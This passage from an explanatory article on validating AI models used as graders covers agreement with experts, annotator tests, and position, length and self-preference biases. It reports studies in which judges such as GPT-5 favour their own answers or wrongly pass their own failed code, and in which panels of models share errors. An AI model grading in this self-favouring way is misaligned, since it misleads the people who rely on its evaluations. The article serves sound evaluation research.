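Physicians marked 85.2% of these criteria as met, and Ren's figures imply that GPT-5 marked about 62.4% as met. Two judges assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 58.7% of the criteria (0.852 × 0.624 + 0.148 × 0.376). The observed agreement was 71.8%, so GPT-5's kappa is (0.718 − 0.587) / (1 − 0.587), or 0.32.

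The first three columns of figures below are Ren's, and the last two follow from them.

| Judge | Overall agreement | Where physicians said "met" | Where physicians said "not met" | Kappa | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.48 | 70.5% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.49 | 74.1% |
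| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.42 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.38 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.32 | 76.0% |

GPT-5 came last of the five models on overall agreement and on kappa, but tied for first when met and unmet criteria counted equally. It was strict, catching more of the unmet criteria than any other model but rejecting many that physicians accepted. That might suit a hospital looking for dangerous omissions, but not someone estimating a chatbot's average quality, because across all labels GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians did. Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B, which marked them as met 3.8 points less often than physicians did.

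Adding the 19 points back might not solve the problem, because the gap between two judges' scores is often uneven. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored one model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grader had on the whole of HealthBench but 6.4 points lower on a subset called Consensus, so subtracting a constant can't correct both scores.

### The human-to-human ceiling

Physicians also disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match all of them. A common measure of agreement is macro F1, which gives the "met" and "not met" labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports values of 0.569 to 0.730 between pairs of physicians on complex judgements such as diagnosis and safety, and 0.47 to 0.71 between models and physicians.

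A model can agree with human experts more often than they agree with each other, although many evaluators treat agreement between humans as a ceiling. If two experts are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other about 70% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them 82% of the time. A model may also exceed human agreement by matching the majority view, as with GPT-4 on MT-Bench. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against individual physicians on the HealthBench labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. This makes Gemma a good predictor of what physicians will say, but it doesn't establish that its medical answers are more accurate than theirs.

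### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures defines how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, a person who labels data. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The evaluator leaves out one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or the absent person better matches the people who remain. Let F be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent annotator, and G the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

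F > G − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The evaluator repeats the comparison for each annotator, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three lawyers and GPT-5 each pass or fail 100 answers about housing law. The first lawyer matches the other two better than GPT-5 does on 20 answers, GPT-5 matches them better on 15, and they tie on 65. GPT-5 therefore does at least as well as the lawyer on 80 answers (F = 0.80), and the lawyer does at least as well as GPT-5 on 85 (G = 0.85). With ε at 0.2, GPT-5 beats the first lawyer, and it will pass the whole test if it also beats the other two. With ε at 0.1, the evidence is too weak to say it beats the first lawyer. An oracle can therefore pass while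 being somewhat worse than the expert it replaces. That may be acceptable when experts are expensive, but the evaluator shouldn't describe the result as expert-level accuracy.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. With a suitable prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. However, a pass can be misleading when the labels are lopsided. In one dataset, annotators gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 passed on this aspect because it also gave mostly top scores, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time.

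A later version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), covers GPT-5's successors. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small allowance. Unlike the earlier version, it does not need the same people to label every item. With each model's best prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17 datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16 of 20. One dataset of photographs had known answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

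The test is a poor fit for questions like the dying father's. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, even though it misrepresented the smaller one. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when people barely agree, because random labels can pass. They note that any test based on human labels is limited by biases the humans share with the model.

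### Physicians and GPT-5's successors

In medicine, newer models have agreed closely with experts on tasks that required little judgement. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did narrow tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a longer text. A clinician checked the results and found that at least 95% of what it extracted was correct and that it missed at most 4%. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), GPT-5.4 compared diagnoses and treatment plans with reference answers. Its average kappa with two senior physicians was 0.92 for diagnosis and 0.89 for treatment.

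Agreement was much lower when the judge had no reference. Feng and colleagues took questions that physicians had asked in practice and collected answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. They had 149 physicians make 1,156 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, and the three general models judged the same pairs. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Averaged over five aspects of quality, the correlation was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three models gave −0.07.

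GPT-5.5 did badly partly because it rated its own answers highly, while the physicians placed them last on every aspect. The models mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so they would have been good enough for someone who only wanted to know the best system. These correlations are coarse because four systems form only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking moves the correlation for one aspect by a third.

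The physicians are an imperfect reference too. They agreed with one another 74% to 77% of the time, but their weighted kappa, which counts near-misses as partial agreement, was only 0.09 to 0.38. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the survey, although the physicians didn't know which system wrote each answer.

### From agreement to accuracy

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations, such as nursing and accounting. Professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work for 220 tasks, spending more than an hour on each comparison. OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed with a professional 65.7% of the time, about 5 points below the 70.8% agreement between two professionals.

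To see what it might mean for accuracy, suppose that every verdict is simply right or wrong, that judges make their mistakes independently, and that they err equally often in both directions. Let h be a professional's accuracy. Two professionals agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

h² + (1 − h)² = 0.708

h = (1 + √(2 × 0.708 − 1)) / 2 = 0.822

If m is the grader's accuracy, the same reasoning gives

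mh + (1 − m)(1 − h) = 0.657

m = (0.657 − 0.178) / 0.645 = 0.743

The professionals are therefore right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%, or 75% if we start from the rounded figures of 71% and 66%. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the two gaps are related:

h − m = (0.708 − 0.657) / (2h − 1) = 0.051 / 0.645 = 0.079

A gap of 5 points in agreement with the professionals corresponds to a gap of nearly 8 points in accuracy, because the professionals' own mistakes shrink the measured gap. This effect is larger when the professionals are less accurate. If they were right only 70% of the time, a 5-point gap in agreement would mean a 12.5-point gap in accuracy.

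The assumption of independent errors is the hardest to defend. Two lawyers who trained in the same year may both remember the old notice period, and their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. If the errors of two judges have covariance c, their agreement rises by 2c. The table shows three situations that would all produce GDPval's figures. "Shared" means a correlation of about 0.22 between two judges' errors.

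| Relation between errors | Professionals' accuracy | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 82% | 74% |
| Professionals share errors with one another, but not with the grader | 75% | 81% |
| Professionals and grader all share errors | 75% | 63% |

The grader is better than the professionals in the second row and much worse in the third. Finding out which row is true would require a stronger panel to re-examine a sample of the work, including cases where the grader and the professionals agreed.

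Professionals in GDPval could also declare a tie, and a tie set against a win counts as half an agreement, so the accuracy figures are only a rough guide. Agreement also varied around the average from system to system. The grader agreed less with professionals when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models, which is a problem for anyone using it to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

### Debate speeches and mathematics

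An oracle can rank systems correctly and still give them the wrong scores. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech, and the organisers had mixed in control speeches to identify careless raters. The stronger models mostly ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores.

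The size of this difference depended on the speech's source. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches generated by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. An evaluator who used it as an oracle would rank the two sources correctly but greatly exaggerate the gap between them.

The study also shows why one measure of agreement isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were distributed more like human scores, but it was worse at ranking the speeches. Kappa is more informative for someone who will use the scores themselves, but someone who only needs a ranking learns more from a rank correlation.

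Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check a model judge without asking experts for their opinions. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu et al., 2025) found that model judges tended to favour the stronger of two models even when its answer was wrong. Simple features of the text, such as its parts of speech, were enough to predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts.

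A judge can look quite accurate by recognising the stronger model's style, without checking any of the mathematics. Suppose one model solves 80% of problems and another solves 60%, independently of each other. On the problems that only one of them solves, the stronger model is right 73% of the time (0.32 out of 0.44), so a judge that always picked its answer would score 73%. The judges that Stephan and colleagues tested consistently identified the better model, but were of little use for picking the better answer. An evaluator who needs to trust individual labels should validate them one at a time, because a correct ranking of systems is weak evidence that the labels are right.

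### GPT-5 and the federal judges

In an earlier experiment, Klerman and Spamann asked 61 US federal judges to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a made-up case. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and a court had put her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. Some judges sat in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the state in which the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties had lived.

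In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same documents as the human judges. GPT-5 reached the answer the designers considered correct in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions of the case. The judges did so 52% of the time.

Some of the judges' departures look like plain mistakes. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and several misread where the passenger had lived at the time. Others may have been legitimate readings of the law. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's flexible standard has only one right answer, and they quote a judge who gave sensible reasons for preferring the state where the accident happened. Judges may also have avoided the cap because they thought it unjust. They applied it in 31% of cases, while the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

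The results for the separate versions suggest that a sense of justice explains only part of the pattern. When South Dakota's standard pointed to Kansas law, which capped compensation, only 18% to 33% of judges followed it, as we would expect if they disliked the cap. But when the standard pointed to Nebraska law, which allowed full compensation, between 25% and 46% still chose Kansas law, leaving the injured passenger worse off. Under Wyoming's clear rule, two-thirds of the judges in one version broke the rule to avoid the cap, which may have been just but is hard to defend as an interpretation of the rule. Each version had only about eight judges, so these percentages are rough.

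*Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran's earlier study of GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal, gives another reason not to assume that human departures are wise. When the defendant was sympathetic, judges upheld the conviction more often if precedent favoured reversing it than if precedent favoured upholding it, a pattern that no obvious theory of justice would justify.

Whether GPT-5 was the better judge depends on how the evaluator defines Y*. If Y* is what the stated law requires, GPT-5 was right under Wyoming's rule and at least defensible in South Dakota. If Y* is the most just outcome, GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence, because the designers' answer key doesn't measure justice. A single judge working alone for 50 minutes isn't a good guide to the most just outcome either. A validation study could separate the two definitions by asking every judge first what the law requires and then what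 the court should do.

GPT-5 also relied on the documents it received. Kansas's supreme court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after the original experiment, but when Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 about the cap, it followed the documents and said Kansas still had one. An outdated housing code would presumably mislead it too.

### When nobody better is available

When an evaluator can't find or afford a better judge, or the answers are too hard for any expert to check, the evaluator can still look for particular kinds of failure.

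One method is to plant flaws. Take 80 answers that a lawyer has already verified, and change one thing in each, such as replacing the current notice period with the old one. Then give the oracle both the altered and the untouched answers, in random order. The untouched ones are essential, since an oracle that marked everything down would otherwise appear to catch every flaw. Suppose it marks down 60 of the altered answers (75%) and 4 of the untouched ones (5%). If it then marks down 20% of a chatbot's ordinary answers, we can estimate the share p that are really flawed:

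0.75p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.20

p = 0.15 / 0.70 = 21%

This estimate assumes that natural flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones. Flaws that a model invents for the test may be too obvious, so it is better to copy mistakes that lawyers have corrected.

Consistency checks don't need an expert. The evaluator can take two replies that differ only in whether they give the notice period as 24 or 48 hours, and ask the oracle separately whether each is correct. If the oracle approves both replies in 12% of such pairs, at least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 6% of all its verdicts are wrong. The evaluator can also change details that shouldn't matter. The legal experiment did this by varying how sympathetic the two parties were, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, which had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. Such checks can only establish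 a minimum error rate, because a consistent oracle can still be wrong.

The evaluator can also try the oracle first in a subject where experts can check the answers but non-experts can't. Law students might grade answers about housing law, first on their own and then with the oracle's verdicts and reasons, while lawyers grade the same answers separately. If the oracle brings the students' grades much closer to the lawyers', that is some reason to trust it on related questions that lawyers can't settle. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test for this situation, which compares how well the model and a group of non-experts match a single trusted expert.

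A rehearsal is more informative if its questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the oracle agrees with lawyers on 90% of the questions they can check in ten minutes, 80% of those that take an hour and 65% of those that take a day. It would be unwise to expect more than 65% on questions that no lawyer can answer.

Questions of value need a different kind of test. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of moral judgement in language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 tested whether the verdicts fell within reasonable limits. With the second kind of test, an evaluator could accept an oracle that prefers either the candid or the reassuring reply to the dying father's question, but reject one that prefers the reply with invented sales figures.

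## Testing for biases that careful deliberation would correct

A comparison with experts shows how large an oracle's error is, but seldom what causes it. An evaluator can often find a cause by editing an answer. Suppose we pad the reply to the tenant without adding any information, and GPT-5 scores both versions. If careful judges would give the two versions the same score, Y* cancels when we subtract one from the other. On average, then,

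Y(padded) − Y(original) = b(padded) − b(original)

where b is the oracle's bias. The whole difference is bias, and we can measure it without knowing Y*. The test does assume that the edit leaves Y* unchanged. That is safe when we only swap the order of two answers, but less safe for formatting, because bullet points can make a reply easier to read.

As with outdated law, a bias towards padding distorts a comparison only if one system pads its answers more than the other.

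### Answer position

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites evidence that language models give extra weight to earlier text, which may be why the order of two answers can change a verdict. This can't be the whole explanation, since some judges favour the second answer.

The test is to show each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer comes first in a share f₁ of the pairs, and whichever comes second in a share f₂. Ignoring ties, the first position wins this share of all verdicts:

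½ + (f₁ − f₂)/2

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far 21 AI judges departed from an even split between the first and second answers on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Order therefore decided GPT-5.4's verdict on at least 16.6% of pairs, twice its departure from an even split. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so GPT-5.4 may do better in normal use.

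Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same pairs again. It would therefore look excellent in a test that only ran it several times in one order.

An even split can also hide a problem, because f₁ and f₂ may cancel, so the evaluator should report how many verdicts flip. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges had to choose between summaries, and swapping the order flipped from 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

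Results from one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. On the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order of the answers in 908 pairs. In 794 of these it chose whichever answer was shown second, and in one it chose whichever was shown first.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't recover the information lost when verdicts flip. If half of them flip, the evaluator makes two calls per pair and learns which answer is better in only half the pairs. A judge that is allowed to answer "equal" can avoid arbitrary choices, but the evaluator should check whether it gives that answer in both orders.

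### Length and style

People often prefer longer, neatly formatted answers, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to reward length and formatting for their own sake. The best test is to pad or trim an answer while keeping its content the same. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" did this by padding answers with repeated lists.

Recent evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict; the correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. This is reassuring, but longer answers may also be better or worse in substance, and such differences could cancel out a real preference for length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judges and none in a fourth, Skywork. It also warns that a judge's overall agreement with people may not reveal such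 biases.

Style preferences differ even more between judges. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) asked three judges to choose between a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet point in front. The table shows how often each chose the bulleted version in Turkish.

| Judge | Answers of one or two words | Answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 81% |
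| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89% | 65% |

An evaluator who tested DeepSeek only on short answers would conclude that it slightly prefers plain text. The test answers should therefore be about as long as the answers the oracle will grade. Ballı also presented the two versions in a fixed order, so some of the apparent style preference could be a position preference. This makes Gemini's near-zero figures the most doubtful.

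If formatting is not part of the definition of quality, a program can strip it before the answers go to the oracle. Differences in length are harder to remove without changing content. The evaluator can instruct the oracle not to reward length, repeat the padding test to see whether the instruction worked, and correct for length statistically if it didn't.

### Preference for its own or its family's answers

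An oracle may rate its own answers highly because they are good, because it misses their flaws, or because they resemble what it would write. We can separate these explanations only by using items with known answers.

Suppose GPT-5 and a rival answer 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. GPT-5 is right on 60 and the rival on 40. As a judge, GPT-5 then picks its own answer on 70 questions, an apparent bias of 10 points. The answer key shows that it picked its own answer on 57 of the 60 questions it got right and on 13 of the 40 it got wrong. The 57 choices were correct, so the unearned preference is 13 out of 40, or 32.5%.

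Even those 13 choices may not be favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong is likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If GPT-5 chooses the other model's wrong answer on 12 of the 40 questions, favouritism is needed to explain only one of the 13 times it chose its own.

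Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. In one of the clear cases that remained, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers on a set of multiple-choice exam questions a 65.4% chance of winning, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the models were older than GPT-5, and for the subjective tasks the "known" answers came from other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which supplied some of those answers, notes that its model judges may have biases of their own.

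*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested GPT-5 and eleven other models as judges of code. The judges predicted whether code for 177 programming problems would pass each of 5,685 tests, and the researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models, the highest ratio of the twelve judges.

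That figure sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests, and a judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20. The experiment also lacked Roytburg and colleagues' control. When GPT-5's own code fails, GPT-5 has already missed the fault once while writing it, so we would expect it to miss the fault again. But it can often solve a problem that a weaker model failed, and so see why that model's code is wrong.

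On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, the ratio was 1.54, and GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did. One of the five panel members also came from OpenAI, so the true gap may be larger. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

Favouritism and shared blind spots distort comparisons between OpenAI's models and a competitor's in the same way, but they need different remedies. Hiding the author's name can help against favouritism, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels push verdicts in both directions. It can't help a judge detect a fault that it would miss under any label, though a judge from another model family may detect it. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families reduced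 self-preference without eliminating it. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on their instruction-following test.

### Confident and authoritative wording

A judge that can't check a claim may judge it by how trustworthy it sounds. To test for this, we can write three versions of the tenant's reply. One says the notice period is probably 24 hours, another says it is definitely 24 hours, and a third says the state housing department has confirmed it. The period is wrong in all three, and a careful panel would score the last two no higher than the first, so GPT-5 shows a bias if it scores either of them higher.

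The evaluator should repeat the test with the correct period of 48 hours. A small rise in confidence is not a fault there, because the answer is right. The evaluator can also vary the endorser, from a neighbour to a judge, because *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) measures authority bias across levels of expertise.

There is less evidence on strong judges for this bias than for position or length bias. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compared a model judge with an answer key on medical exam questions. The two larger Gemma 4 models scored 5.5 and 5.9 points higher with the judge than with the key, which the paper attributes to fluent medical prose. But the models' output limit had cut off 57% of the responses, and the program that matched answers to the key often failed on those, so some of the gap may come from matching errors.

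A search tool or a checked reference answer should reduce this bias, because the oracle can then consult the housing code and needs to rely less on tone. Before the oracle reads the answers, the evaluator can also remove unverified endorsements.

### Taking sides where people disagree

Careful people stay divided on some questions, and an oracle that always picks the same side misrepresents that division. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Five models answered the questions themselves and often chose a neutral reply when one was offered. Each model then judged two short essays, one for each side, and could declare a tie.

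GPT-4o's rate of neutral verdicts fell by 79 percentage points on political and other controversies, and by 54 on moral dilemmas. Scoring the essays separately helped in some cases. On moral dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral 45 points less often when it compared the essays directly, but when it scored them separately, it gave equal scores 13 points more often than it had given neutral answers.

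These models date from 2024. The measure can also overstate bias, because two essays are rarely equally good and a judge may favour one only because it is better argued. A stricter test for the question about the dying father would use ten candid and ten reassuring replies that hospice staff consider equally well written. If GPT-5 rates the candid reply higher in 95 of the 100 pairs, while careful panels split twelve to eight, it is biased towards candour.

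Allowing ties and scoring replies separately can both help. If the preference remains, the evaluator should not use GPT-5 to decide a winner on such questions.

### Errors that models share

The edits above won't expose a mistake that the oracle shares with the systems it grades, such as the old 24-hour rule. A panel of other models may miss it too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It excludes other questions because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared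 with 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Suppose the model used as the key gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60, with both right on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, 9 wrong answers are marked correct, and the weaker model scores 55 + 9 = 64 instead of 60. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 77 of the 80 that the key has right. Both are wrong on 7 and give the same answer on about 4 of them, so the stronger model scores 81 instead of 90.

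A true gap of 30 points has shrunk to 17. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real data: markers overrated weaker models, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. The 2025 version of GPT-5 may therefore underrate its successors if used to grade them. The effect may be smaller in practice, because a judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer can do better than one that only compares answers with its own.

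*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested judges that read free-text answers. It first measured how similar each pair of models was with the formula for Cohen's kappa, taking chance agreement to be how often two models of that accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

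Nine judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65 even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

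In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Goel and colleagues used models from 2024 and can't show that similarity causes the higher marks. But the trend suggests that a stronger oracle's errors may not be more independent.

The next table shows how a panel can agree and be wrong. Three judges mark ten replies to tenants, and each judge gets seven right.

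| Replies | Correct verdict | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clear, correct replies | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two replies citing repealed law | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Pass** |
| One correct but curt reply | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One correct reply without a citation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| One correct but hesitant reply | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

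Voting corrects the three separate mistakes and raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, but it doesn't correct the two mistakes about the repealed law, which all three judges make. The judges are unanimous on seven replies, including those two, so an evaluator who sent only the split votes to a lawyer would miss both of the panel's errors. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together on only 2.7% of replies (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 20% here.

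Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found this pattern in a real panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people for each of 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and Kohli used a rearrangement of the averaging formula for repeated calls to convert this into a number of independent votes:

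9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share. But that can't explain the whole result, because the panel had only about 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Keeping one model from each family didn't help either, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

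A panel of judges can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but it beat every individual judge. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model family helped more than adding a prompt.

Giving the judges information that the graded systems lacked, such as the current housing code, is a more promising way to reduce shared errors than adding models.

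### The 32-point effect that did not exist

A bias test can itself be faulty. Ballı's study first tested whether judges could tell a true answer from a made-up one in Turkish and English. GLM-5.2 chose the true answer 96% of the time in English and 64% in Turkish, but DeepSeek wrote the Turkish answers, while the English ones came from an existing test set.

Every standard check seemed to confirm the 32-point gap. It appeared with 50 items and remained with 500, where the 95% interval for the Turkish figure was 60% to 68%. GLM's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English, offered a plausible explanation. Ballı then ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead. GLM scored 100% on Gemini's items and 61% on DeepSeek's, which looked like a real interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the items.

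The real cause was a setting that limited output to five tokens. This was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it also applied when DeepSeek wrote its answers, and it cut the made-up ones to about two words. Ballı discovered this only by reading them. Of the made-up answers, 81.0% began with a cut-off phrase such as "Of course", and 12.2% were copies of the true answer, which left those questions with no right choice. The rest were other fragments. After Ballı raised the limit, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's items as well.

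The checks failed because they all examined the judges' verdicts, and the fault was in the items. More items gave a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before calculating any statistics. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. Twenty items will catch a collapse like this one but could easily miss a rare fault.

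Where possible, a program should plant the flaws, because a program can also check that each one is there. Ballı had a program change one number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately skip the other 20. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20 unchanged sentences. The same comparison would work for the altered notice periods in a test of planted flaws.

Cut-off text can also affect ordinary evaluations. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a hidden limit cut off some of the text the judge was meant to read. Rejudging 449 affected rows changed 52 verdicts, some in each direction, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average score.

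We can't count on a judge to notice when an answer has been cut off. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared 35 cut-off answers from a dental coaching system with 365 complete ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported made-up content 33 percentage points more often in the cut-off answers, while Granite-4.2-30B reported it only 1 point more often. A good report gives the share of cut-off outputs and unreadable verdicts for each judge, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) does.

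### The checks in order

Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeated runs, two different benchmarks and a position bias below 0.10. But a bias of 0.05 could invalidate a close comparison and be harmless in a lopsided one, so evaluators would do better to start from δ, the smallest difference in quality that would change the decision. They can then multiply each bias's effect by the difference in how often the systems trigger it. If the product could plausibly reach δ, the oracle is unfit for that comparison unless they can remove the bias.

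1. **Read the raw items.** Read at least 20 from each condition, exactly as the oracle received them, and compare their lengths. If any are cut off or identical when they should differ, discard the verdicts and fix the fault before blaming the oracle.

2. **Repeat the calls and swap the order.** Count the verdicts that change in identical runs, then those that change with the order. The oracle is unfit for direct comparisons if the pairs with stable verdicts are too few to detect a difference of δ.

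3. **Edit length, format and tone.** Change one feature at a time in about 200 answers. Suppose padding adds 0.05 to the score, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.07, and one chatbot pads its answers 40 points more often than the other. The distortion could reach 0.028, which disqualifies the oracle if δ is 0.02 but not if it is 0.10.

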